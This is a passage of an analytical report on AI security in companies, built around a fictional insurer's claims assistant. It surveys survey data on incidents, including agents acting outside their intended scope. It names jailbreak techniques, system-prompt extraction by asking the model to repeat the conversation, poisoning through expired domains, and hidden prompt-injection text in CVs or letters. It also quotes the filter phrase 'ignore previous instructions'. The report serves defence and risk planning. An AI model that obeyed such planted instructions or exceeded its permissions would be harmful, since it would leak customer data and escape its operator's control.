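# AI security in firms: whether it is a separate discipline, where incidents come from, and what spending before an incident achieves

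## What AI security covers and the terms it uses

AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and their connections to other software against deliberate attack and misuse. These systems include website chatbots, assistants that search a firm's internal files, and agents, which are AI models that can take actions, such as calling software tools or changing files, as well as produce text. Few firms build such a system from scratch. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that most products include models, datasets or code libraries made by someone else, and that the buyer can seldom inspect how they were made. The firm then adds its own instructions, documents, tools and logins. An attacker can target any of these parts, many of which are ordinary software with common weaknesses.

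### Three activities under one name

People use "AI security" for at least three different activities. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give each a keyword:

- Secure: protecting the AI systems that a firm runs, along with their data and suppliers. An insurer that sets premiums with a model has to keep outsiders from tampering with it.
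- Defend: using AI to protect ordinary systems, for example with software that sifts a flood of security alerts and picks out the real threats.
- Thwart: protecting the firm against attackers who use AI themselves, say to write convincing malicious emails.

From here on, "AI security" means protecting AI systems. This report covers AI-assisted defence and AI-assisted attack only where a budget or statistic combines them with AI security. For example, a company may book an AI tool for sorting alerts under AI security although the tool protects no AI system, and answers to a survey question about "AI-related attacks" can include phishing emails that criminals wrote with a chatbot. The activities also overlap, since the alert-sorting tool is itself an AI system, and an attacker who misled it could hide attacks from the people relying on it.

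The term "AI" is no better defined. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave it undefined, and their examples range from large language models to search engines and expert systems. A firm that uses this broad reading will count many more AI systems than one that counts only chatbots. Participants at a NIST workshop held to inform the next draft said a consistent taxonomy was needed.

### One request through a firm's assistant

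Suppose a claims handler at an insurer asks the firm's assistant to summarise the file on a customer's water damage, then email the customer the next steps. The insurer is fictional, but the request's route follows the enterprise designs described in two sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, use a document-search assistant as their test case.

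The handler's text first passes through a login and then a gateway, a server that checks traffic and routes it to the services behind it. An attacker here wants to impersonate the handler, which may require only a stolen password. Someone with a valid login may instead want a jailbreak, which is wording that gets the model past restrictions its owner has set. Vassilev and colleagues catalogue jailbreak methods, including role-play, requests in encodings such as Base64, and translation into languages that the model's safety training barely covered.

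Software then puts the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the handler's text. These might tell the model to be brief and never to discuss other customers. An attacker may want to override the system prompt, or to read it because it can contain trade knowledge and shows which rules to get around. Vassilev and colleagues report work in which a few fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

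The assistant also needs the claim file, which it gets through retrieval-augmented generation. An embedding model turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request, and the software adds the best matches to the prompt. An attacker might want to read this database because it holds the firm's documents in one searchable place. Sometimes an attacker can get text from it just by asking the model, which can repeat word for word what its designers wanted it only to summarise.

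The attacker could instead want to write to the store, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the applicant never touches the recruiter's system. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. A claimant could do the same as the applicant by hiding instructions in a letter that the insurer scans and files. The claimant cannot see the rest of the prompt but does not need to. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the term "contribute"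 for this ability to add data without reading what is there, and consider it unusually common and damaging in AI.

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection is hard to fix completely. Attackers may also target the model itself to copy it, corrupt it or recover its training data.

The model calls a tool by naming it and filling in the inputs in its output. Surrounding software runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next prompt. This loop repeats until the task is done, and it is what makes the assistant an agent. According to David C, tool access raises the possible damage from prompt injection to the worst that an attacker could do with the same tools. A tool's description also becomes part of the prompt, so anyone who can alter the description can add instructions there.

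To send the email or open the file, the assistant presents credentials, which are the keys, passwords or tokens that identify it to other systems. If its account can open every claim in the company, anyone who hijacks the assistant can open them too. An attacker may also want to steal the credentials and use them elsewhere. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discuss the example of a coding agent that may hold the login for a firm's private software registry, which a thief could use to publish packages there.

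The standard answer is least privilege, which means giving a person, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. A process that trains a model needs to read the training data but not change it. David C relays a version for language models, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes text from that party. Under that rule, the insurer's assistant could not open other customers' files while a claimant's letter was in its prompt.

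Last, the system writes a log. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs, along with its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a string of failed tool calls can reveal it early. An intruder would want to alter the log to hide what happened, or to read it for hints about the defences. A log with full prompts contains the customer's file, so it needs the same protection as the file.

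### Attacks on the model, and use outside the route

In a data poisoning attack, an adversary controls part of a model's training data. Developers of large models collect text from across the web, and some datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe one practical method, in which an attacker buys expired domains on such a list and fills them with new content. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a pattern that triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen whenever it appears in an input.

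In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and later submits inputs that trigger the backdoor. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an image classifier that screens adverts for extremist content. The attacker must get images with a trigger pattern into the training set, labelled "benign", and later submit adverts with the same pattern. An attacker who cannot buy the advertising space cannot use the backdoor. People often use "poisoning" for the related attack of planting a false document in the insurer's claims store, but that attack leaves the model unchanged, and the firm can undo it by deleting the document.

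Model theft is the copying of a model without its owner's permission. An intruder can break into a server and take the file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, as in any other theft of computer files. An attacker can also send the model many queries and use the answers to reconstruct it, which researchers call model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that this method cannot produce an exact copy, but an attacker can realistically get a substitute that performs about as well, or partial knowledge of the model. One team recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial language models through queries alone. A thief can also use what the copy reveals to plan stronger attacks on the original.

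Model inversion is the recovery of training data from a model, though usage varies. Vassilev and colleagues use two terms, "data reconstruction" and "training data extraction", and treat membership inference separately as a weaker attack that reveals only whether a given record was in the training set. Researchers first showed extraction from language models by planting "canaries", artificial strings that occur nowhere else, in the training data and measuring how readily the model reproduced them. Later work extracted real memorised text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by giving it openings to complete. If a firm rents its model and keeps its records in a document store, a leak is more likely to come from the store. Inversion matters more to a firm that trains or fine-tunes a model on its own records.

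All of this assumes that the request goes through the firm's systems. Shadow AI means using AI tools for work without the firm's approval or knowledge. A handler who pastes the claim file into a personal chatbot account bypasses the gateway and the log, and the firm may never learn where the text went.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, and this scheme applies to AI with little difficulty. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* takes its definitions of confidentiality and integrity from US law.

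Confidentiality means restricting information to those authorised to see it. An email assistant breaches confidentiality when hidden text in a message causes it to forward other messages to an attacker.

Integrity means guarding against improper change or destruction. Researchers have used planted text to make AI systems summarise a source wrongly or suppress it. Vassilev and colleagues note that such changes can be subtle, so a reader may have no reason to check the summary.

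Availability means that people can access a system when they need it. A short injected instruction can make a model do a long, pointless task before it answers. Another can make the model replace ordinary letters with lookalike characters, so that later software calls fail.

Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth category for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which a user gets around restrictions the owner placed on the system's output. If a stranger gets the insurer's website chatbot to write malware, the insurer may not have lost any data or service. Whether the case belongs in its incident figures depends on how it defines an incident.

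### Vulnerability, incident and breach

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. An incident is an event, such as an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, and a breach is an incident in which someone gained unauthorised access to data or systems. An assistant whose account can open every claim has a vulnerability from the day it goes live, but an incident occurs only if someone exploits it or tries to.

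Definitions differ on whether an event that does no harm counts as an incident. A broad definition in NIST's glossary covers any occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises a system or its information, as well as violations of acceptable-use policy. NIST's *cybersecurity incident* entry includes a narrower one, which requires an impact on the organisation that prompts response and recovery. If a filter catches the claimant's hidden text before it reaches the model, that is an incident under the broad definition but probably not under the narrow one. The same is true of the handler's personal chatbot, if company policy forbids it and no harm follows. So if two firms experienced the same events in a year, one could truthfully report hundreds of incidents and the other none.

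### Security and safety

AI safety, the neighbouring field, deals with harm that nobody intended. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two fields by intent and illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number that anyone can compute from the text by a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the two numbers match. This catches accidental errors but not tampering by Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as the text. Similarly, an AI system's good results in ordinary use are little evidence of how it will hold up against an attacker.

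The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* departs from this usage by counting malicious use as a safety matter, as Lin and colleagues note. Each kind of failure can also make the other more likely. For example, an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can crash it, and an overly trusting model is easier to manipulate.

An agent's unprompted mistake falls between AI safety and AI security. Suppose the insurer's assistant, with no hostile text in its prompt, confuses two files and emails one customer's medical report to another. By the test of intent this is a safety failure, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave flaws without an adversary out of their taxonomy. Yet the firm has still disclosed private data, and NIST's broad definition of an incident does not require an attacker. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage whether or not there was an attack. The firm may need an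 investigation to find out whether a planted instruction caused the email, because the log looks much the same either way. This report therefore uses "AI incident" to cover attacks, leaks, and harmful unauthorised actions by an AI system that nobody attacked. Surveys define incidents differently, so each survey figure should appear with its definition.

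## Deciding whether AI security needs its own programme

A firm that runs an assistant like the insurer's can set up an AI security programme with its own staff, tools and budget, or have its existing security team protect the assistant. People who argue about this tend to confuse whether AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary security practice cannot handle with whether those weaknesses call for separate people and money. AI systems do have such weaknesses, but the set is fairly small and probably not enough to justify a separate team at most firms.

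### Why prompt injection has no standard fix

The best technical argument for treating AI differently comes from David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argued in December 2025 that prompt injection differs in kind from SQL injection, the older attack it resembles. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to many databases. Suppose the insurer's staff look up claims by surname, and the program pastes whatever they type into a command that means "find the claims where the surname is '...'". Someone who types `Smith' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every claim.

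Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and supplies the surname separately. Whatever the surname contains, the database only compares it with the surnames on file. The same input now finds nothing, because no customer has that name. The fix also works against inputs nobody has thought of yet.

A language model has no such placeholder for the claimant's letter. It receives the letter and the operator's rules as one sequence of text, and only predicts each token, a word or fragment of a word, from the ones before it. Developers can mark the letter as data, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or run a detector over the letter first. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make it. They can make a successful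 attack less likely, but they don't offer the guarantee that a parameterised query does. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a user tricks into misusing privileges the user does not have. For example, a clerk might ask a print service that can read every file on a server to print the chief executive's contract. The usual fix is to make the service check whether the clerk may read that file. With a language model, it is hard to know whose rights to check, because any text in the prompt may have produced the request. He concludes that firms can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, but that no product will remove it. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining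 risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

He was writing for security professionals and did not ask for a new department. He complained that many people with experience in web security assume prompt injection is conceptually the same as SQL injection. A team that makes this mistake may install a filter and consider the problem solved. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of compromises led to better defaults, and he warned of a similar wave of breaches if developers build AI into their applications without planning for prompt injection.

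### Other arguments for a separate discipline

AI systems are also less predictable than most software. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries warn that an agent may act differently even when its prompts appear identical. The model's output depends partly on chance, and the surrounding context varies. If a program fails to check a password, it will usually do so every time, so one test finds the flaw and a second confirms the repair. But an injection attempt might fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so the tester has to estimate how often it succeeds.

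Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. An engineer can often fix an ordinary vulnerability by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its learned weights, so no single line causes the flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), mostly of Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of image classifiers. Researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, but they have made little progress on preventing this.

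Another argument concerns tools. According to Gartner (2026), a research firm that forecasts the market for AI security products, the security tools that firms already own tend to handle an AI application "like any other software", and their makers would have to change them considerably to cover threats specific to AI. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, give more detail. They work at Tencent, and their report presents the lab's own open-source scanner, so they have a reason to stress what other scanners miss. They describe three gaps:

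- Scanners identify a program by comparing its responses with a database of known signatures, and the mainstream databases largely lack entries for AI software.
- Scanners decide whether a program has a known flaw by comparing version numbers. Some AI projects use build numbers such as b7824, or a "latest" label that moves from one version to the next, and a scanner can misjudge these without any warning.
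- Web scanners look for flaws such as SQL injection, whereas the most severe risks in AI components are more often missing logins, leaked keys and misuse of an agent's tools.

The first two gaps are a reason to update existing scanners, whose makers could close them by adding signatures and better version rules. Gartner itself advises firms to combine their existing security systems with specialised ones.

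The broadest claim comes from Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the whole field published in July. They say AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", because models have become valuable targets, AI is changing how attackers and defenders work, and agents now act with real authority. Their position is much milder than that quotation suggests, since in the same passage they say the field should build on existing security practice and develop new capabilities only where risks specific to AI require them.

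Their agenda rests on expert opinion. The team interviewed senior specialists, held a workshop in which 14 participants scored possible priorities, and asked seven more experts how hard each would be to carry out. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). Irregular's staff helped design the method, and specifications for AI red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclose this conflict, and RAND, the research institute behind much of the work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers.

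Only part of the agenda applies to an ordinary firm. Gekker and colleagues include the use of AI for defence in their definition of AI security and focus on the most capable models. The item they rank most important is a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which an insurer can do nothing about. Some other items do apply to an insurer, such as rules for what agents may access (third by importance) and playbooks for responding to AI incidents (third by cost-effectiveness).

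### The case for treating AI as software

The opposing view has official backing from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published the post *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* in August 2023. In it, Lai and Spring called AI "a type of software system" and wanted its makers to follow the practices expected of any software. "Secure by design" means the maker treats customers' security as a core requirement from the start and ships the product with safe settings. Lai and Spring also asked AI developers to give vulnerabilities public identifiers and to list the components of each model, including its data.

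Lai and Spring accepted that some problems would remain after all this, including images altered to fool a classifier. But they thought such problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. Otherwise, an attacker who wants to change a model's output can break into the server it runs on, which attackers already know how to do.

CISA still held broadly this position in May 2026, when it wrote the guidance on agents with the Australian Signals Directorate and the four other agencies. They advise organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". They argue that agents run on ordinary hardware and networks, and that the line between AI risks and other risks fades as firms build AI into more of their processes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote this guidance five months after publishing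 David C's argument. The two positions are compatible, because a flaw can be new in kind and still be a job for the existing security team, provided that someone on the team understands it.

Sinha and colleagues take a similar position on AI red teaming, which they call a "domain-specific evolution" of red teaming in cyber security. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber security red teaming. None of the cyber security papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported several standard stages, such as scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. A firm's own testers may be more thorough than those in published papers, but these gaps are what one would expect when two groups of specialists seldom work together.

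They argue that an intruder looks for the easiest way in, whether that is the model or a forgotten password. Secure components can be insecure when combined, and a designer can build a secure system from insecure parts by adding the right controls. Security teams have also absorbed big changes before, including the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

### How each side answers the other

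Sinha and colleagues reply that older systems also have flaws that nobody can patch. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors with no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, is inherently insecure and too entrenched to replace. In such cases engineers block the known attacks where they can, make new ones harder and put further defences around the weak part. This is close to what David C recommends for prompt injection. The comparison is limited, though, because an attacker needs to run code on a machine to exploit Spectre, while a claimant can attempt prompt injection by writing a letter.

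That difference also weakens Lai and Spring's point about which attack is easiest. They wrote about classifiers, where an attacker might well find it simpler to break into the server than to craft a deceptive image. But an attacker can reach an assistant that reads incoming email just by sending it a message. For some agents, the AI-specific attack may therefore be the easier one, and a firm cannot wait until everything else is secure before defending against it.

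Supporters of separation also worry about timing. As Sinha and colleagues describe their argument, forcing AI red teaming into the structures of cyber security would impose the wrong model on a field that is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if AI systems differ in kind from software, their vulnerabilities do not. This is the weakest part of their paper. It conflicts with David C's account of prompt injection, and their evidence, that attackers ignore the distinction, is persuasive only on the narrower question of who should test the system.

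The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies behind the advice tell firms to use established frameworks, but they also say that tools for securing AI agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. A firm that follows the advice will therefore need someone who can fill the gaps in its existing framework.

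### What AI vendors accept as a security flaw

The reports that AI companies accept from outsiders are one indication of what they treat as a security problem. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay people who find and report vulnerabilities, or publish disclosure policies, which explain how to report them without payment. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied these policies at 264 AI vendors.

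The researchers took the vendors from Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories and left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They searched for each vendor's policy and collected 168 documents. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and 96 (36%) had no public way to report any flaw. The researchers divided the relevant text from the 48 vendors into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded a random 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

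This is how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
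| Hallucination (confident false output) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and a vendor may fix AI flaws that its policy does not mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention them in its policy but still fixed one in which prompt injection let an attacker run code. The policies also date from 2025 or earlier, so some will have changed. Even so, it is fairly clear that vendors accept a report when the flaw breaks an ordinary security promise, such as keeping one customer's data from another, and are much less willing to when the complaint is about what the model says. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a full fix may be infeasible. OpenAI said that model safety issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly.

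Piao and colleagues see support both for treating AI flaws like other security flaws and for handling them separately. If a command leaks customer data, it hardly matters whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt, and most vendors seem to agree, since 82% have no specific policy for AI. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 pay for them on the same scale as for other flaws, nine pay more and four pay less. However, some vendors send AI reports to a separate address, possibly because a different department handles them. Piao and colleagues suggest, half seriously, that software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists the AI ones.

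The exclusions matter to a firm that buys AI. If a customer talks the insurer's chatbot into offensive or false statements, the model's maker may not treat this as a flaw, so the insurer may not get a fix. Somebody at the insurer then has to decide whether to limit what the chatbot can do or accept the risk.

### Nine failures and the controls for them

Whether a firm needs new people depends on how many of its likely failures its existing controls don't cover. The table sorts nine failures by whether existing controls would cover them. These classifications are judgements, based mainly on the attacks Yang and colleagues describe and the controls the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend.

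| Failure | Familiar control | Verdict | What changes for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model server is open to the internet without a login | Logins and network restrictions | Works unchanged | Nothing, once someone knows the server exists |
| A public web server exposes a file with the firm's AI service keys | Secure key storage and prompt replacement | Works unchanged | A thief can also run up usage charges |
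| The assistant's account can open every customer's file | Least privilege | Works unchanged | The agent needs an account of its own |
| A model-serving program has a known flaw | Vulnerability scanning | Needs adapting | The scanner has to recognise the program and its version labels |
| A downloaded model file contains malicious code | Scanning of outside code libraries | Needs adapting | The scan has to cover model files |
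| A supplier rewrites a tool's description to steer the agent | Approved list of software and versions | Needs adapting | Someone has to review the wording as well as the code |
| An agent deletes records and nobody knows why | Logs and incident investigation | Needs adapting | Logs need prompts and tool calls, and a replay may turn out differently |
| Hidden text in a letter redirects the agent | Input checking | No equivalent | No check reliably separates data from instructions |
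| A user talks the model past its restrictions | Patching | No equivalent | Training and filters only lower the success rate |

"No equivalent" means that no familiar control removes the flaw, but familiar controls can still limit the damage. For example, if the assistant cannot open other customers' files, the hidden text in the letter cannot make it leak them. The agencies also recommend that a person approve any action that is hard to reverse, and that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

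Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. Yang and colleagues say that malicious tool descriptions have no analogue in traditional software, which would move that failure down a category. It is in the middle category here because a firm that approves each version of a tool can at least stop a supplier from changing the description unnoticed. Scanning model files is a clearer case, because it applies an existing security step to a new type of file. *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity*, a white paper from Cisco, which sells security products, pairs it with the ordinary practice of listing a program's outside components and checking them for known flaws.

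Least privilege also takes more work with agents than the table suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a support agent that checks its permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who later compromises one of its components can use functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. Least privilege is an old principle, but a firm that reviews permissions once a year may have to enforce them at every call.

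Counting the table's rows does not show how common each failure is. If most incidents come from the failures at the top, better use of existing controls will help most. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) does trace many AI-related breaches to familiar weaknesses. The mix of failures will also vary between firms. A company that only rents a chatbot with no tools faces little risk of an agent deleting records, while one whose agents read outside email and make payments is exposed to most of the failures in the table.

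### Choosing who does the work

A firm can set up a separate AI security team, place AI specialists inside its security team, or share the work among the departments that buy, build and approve AI systems. None of the sources here compares how firms fared under these arrangements, so firms have to choose by reasoning about the work involved. One relevant case is the letter with hidden text instructing the insurer's assistant to email another customer's file to the claimant.

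A separate team would probably know the attack well and test for it properly. But the most useful fix is to restrict the assistant's account, and in most firms the main security or IT department manages accounts. The AI team would have to ask that department and wait, so it might instead buy a filter, which it can do on its own, and leave the account unchanged. A separate team makes more sense in a company that trains or sells models, where the model is a valuable asset and the unfamiliar failures come up daily. Of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues found most supportive of AI reports, which include Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, five ran a dedicated channel for those reports.

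Specialists inside the security team can get the account changed more easily, because they work with the people who control it. They can also explain why a filter is not enough. The top three failures in the table need no AI expertise, the middle four need someone to adapt a control that the team already runs, and the last two require someone to decide whether to allow a particular use at all. Placing specialists inside the security team suits that mix of work, and it should be the default for a firm that runs agents but does not build models. In a medium-sized firm, the specialists might be one person. Urgent general work could take up all of that person's time, so the firm should set aside hours and money for AI security even if it creates no new team.

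Shared ownership brings in people who know what the assistant is for. The claims department can say whether the assistant needs to send email without approval, which a security specialist may not know. But each department may assume that another has dealt with the letter. Sharing can work for a small firm with a few low-risk tools, as long as one named person can switch a system off and one named manager accepts the remaining risk. Larger firms also need some sharing, since security staff should not decide on their own how much risk the claims business takes.

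Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 19% of organisations in IBM's annual breach study said they coordinated their governance and security teams on AI. Governance teams set the rules on which AI uses the firm allows. According to IBM's report, poor coordination could lead to "blind spots, policy conflicts, and slower response times".

All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so the figure does not show whether firms without one coordinate any better. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that respondents could choose several answers from a list, so those who did not tick coordination may still have done some. The study did not use a statistical sample, and IBM sells security products that the findings favour. Still, coordination was the least reported of the substantive governance practices on the list, behind adversarial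 testing at 25% and strict approval of AI deployments at 38%. That fits the idea that many firms have a gap between the people who write the rules and those who enforce them, but it cannot show that closing the gap would have prevented a breach.

### Signs that the choice was wrong

Each arrangement tends to fail differently, and a firm can often notice the problem before an attacker does. If the AI team is too separate, its list of AI systems will not match the security team's. Its test reports will describe the model at length but hardly mention the server, the accounts or the connected software. Its findings will stay open for months because another department has to make the changes. During an incident, the staff who watch for attacks may not receive the assistant's logs or know how to read them.

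If the firm has folded AI into general security without adding expertise, its records will understate its AI risk. Staff will close a prompt injection finding after blocking a phrase or adding a stricter instruction to the system prompt, and will not test it again. The scanner will report few AI systems because it does not recognise them. When asked what the assistant could do if an attacker took control of it, the team will describe the filter rather than the assistant's permissions.

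The clearest sign that ownership is shared too loosely is a risk that no one has accepted. For example, the governance team might approve a tool that security later blocks, or security might assume that the approval included a technical review. As a quick check, ComplexDiscovery suggests taking an AI system that the firm approved this quarter and asking who reviewed it, what data it handles and where its outputs go. It also helps to ask who can cut off its access tonight, and whether that person knows they can.

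## Reading the figures on AI incidents in firms

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 put the share of firms with an AI incident anywhere from 13% to nearly 90%. IBM published two very different figures. In July, its *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reported that more than 20% of organisations had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. In October, its *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reported that 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership.

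Both figures can be right, because IBM asked different people about different events. Surveys disagree mostly for the same reason, and none of them measures how many firms in general have an AI incident in a year.

### The main surveys and who paid for them

IBM's breach figures come from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to include questions about the security of firms' AI. The polling company Censuswide ran the October survey, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*.

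The other sponsors also have something to sell:

- HiddenLayer (2026) sells tools that scan AI models, test them and monitor them in use.
- Cequence Security sells protection for agents. It commissioned a survey from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, whose results appear in Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.
- Gravitee sells software for managing agents. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers its November survey, and Gravitee (2026) announced a much higher figure earlier in the year.
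- BSI, the British standards body, gives its figure in BSI's *Human by Design* (2026). BSI publishes a standard for managing AI and certifies firms against it.
- AvePoint sells data governance and agent management software. Its figure is in AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026).

| Study | Sponsor | Respondents | Event asked about | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Ponemon, 2025 | IBM | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach | March 2024 to February 2025 | 13%, with 8% unsure |
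| IBM and Ponemon, 2026 | IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | Breach targeting AI models or applications | March 2025 to February 2026 | More than 20% |
| Censuswide, reported by Nordqvist | IBM | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 staff in Europe and the Gulf | AI-related incident that reached the board or senior leadership | Previous year | 80% |
| HiddenLayer, 2026 | HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders | AI security breach | Past 12 months | No overall rate; 31% did not know |
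| EMA, reported by Mascellino | Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | Agent acting outside its intended scope | Not stated | 65% |
| Gravitee, early 2026 | Gravitee | 750 technology executives | "Experienced or suspected" agent-related security or privacy incident | Past 12 months | 88% |
| Gravitee, reported by DIGIT | Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US | Agent-related security or privacy incident | Past 12 months | 52% |
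| BSI, 2026 | BSI | Organisations, number not stated | "AI failure" | Last year | 75% |
| AvePoint, 2026 | AvePoint | 750 IT, security and AI leaders | At least one "breach" related to generative AI | Past 12 months | 89.5% |

Even the number of people surveyed can be unclear. The press release for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) gives 250 respondents, while the report's web page refers to more than 500 security professionals.

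### What respondents counted as an incident

Suppose that, over one year, the fictional insurer's assistant gets a claim summary wrong, and the handler notices. The firm also finds someone in marketing using an unapproved chatbot. Later, the assistant tries to open a file unrelated to its task, and the system blocks it. No outsider gets in and no data leaves the firm. The insurer would answer "no" to IBM's breach question and "yes" to EMA's, since the blocked attempt was outside the assistant's scope. It would probably answer "yes" to AvePoint's and BSI's questions as well, although BSI's summary of its result does not define "failure".

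AvePoint's high figure probably depends on this kind of broad definition. Respondents reported problems with generative AI that included inaccurate, untrustworthy or altered content (40.1%), insecure code from a coding assistant (33.6%) and the discovery of unapproved AI assistants (20.4%). Only 4.1% said that an unauthorised party had gained access to their AI tools. AvePoint does not explain how it combined the answers into 89.5%, but if all of them count, a firm could be classed as "breached" because a chatbot gave an inaccurate answer.

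The list does include real security events, such as a prompt injection that got past an assistant's safeguards (reported by 39.6%) and an assistant leaking sensitive data (18.5%). So the share with a breach in the ordinary sense is probably well above 4.1%, but the published figures do not show how far above. AvePoint's separate figure for agents, 88.4%, has a similar problem, because one of its "breach types" is insufficient logging, which is a missing control rather than an event. *The State of AI 2026* (2026), by Osterman Research, which ran the survey with AvePoint, calls the events behind the 88.4% "security incidents", a looser term than AvePoint's "breaches".

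EMA's survey is easier to interpret because it separates harm from near misses. Of all respondents, 29% reported an out-of-scope action with measurable impact, and about 36% reported one that they caught before it did material harm. These add up to the 65% who reported any out-of-scope action. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* instead gives the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would mean that 19% of all respondents reported measurable impact.

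Gravitee's two surveys suggest that including suspected incidents can greatly raise the reported figure. In the earlier survey, 88% of firms said they had "experienced or suspected" an incident, while in the later one 52% said they had experienced one. The samples also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. But a real fall of that size seems unlikely, since the share of firms running more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November.

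Figures are also higher when they cover a longer period. Kroll, a risk advisory firm, found that 76% of businesses had experienced a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. If every firm had the same chance of an incident each year, and the years were independent, the one-year figure would be about 51%, since 49% of firms would have no incident in a given year and 24% (0.49 × 0.49) would have none in either year. In practice the same firms probably have incidents repeatedly, which would make the one-year figure higher.

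### Who answered

IBM's study uses a stricter definition than most, but its sample is unusual. In 2025, 13% of 600 organisations is 78 firms. For a random sample of that size, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

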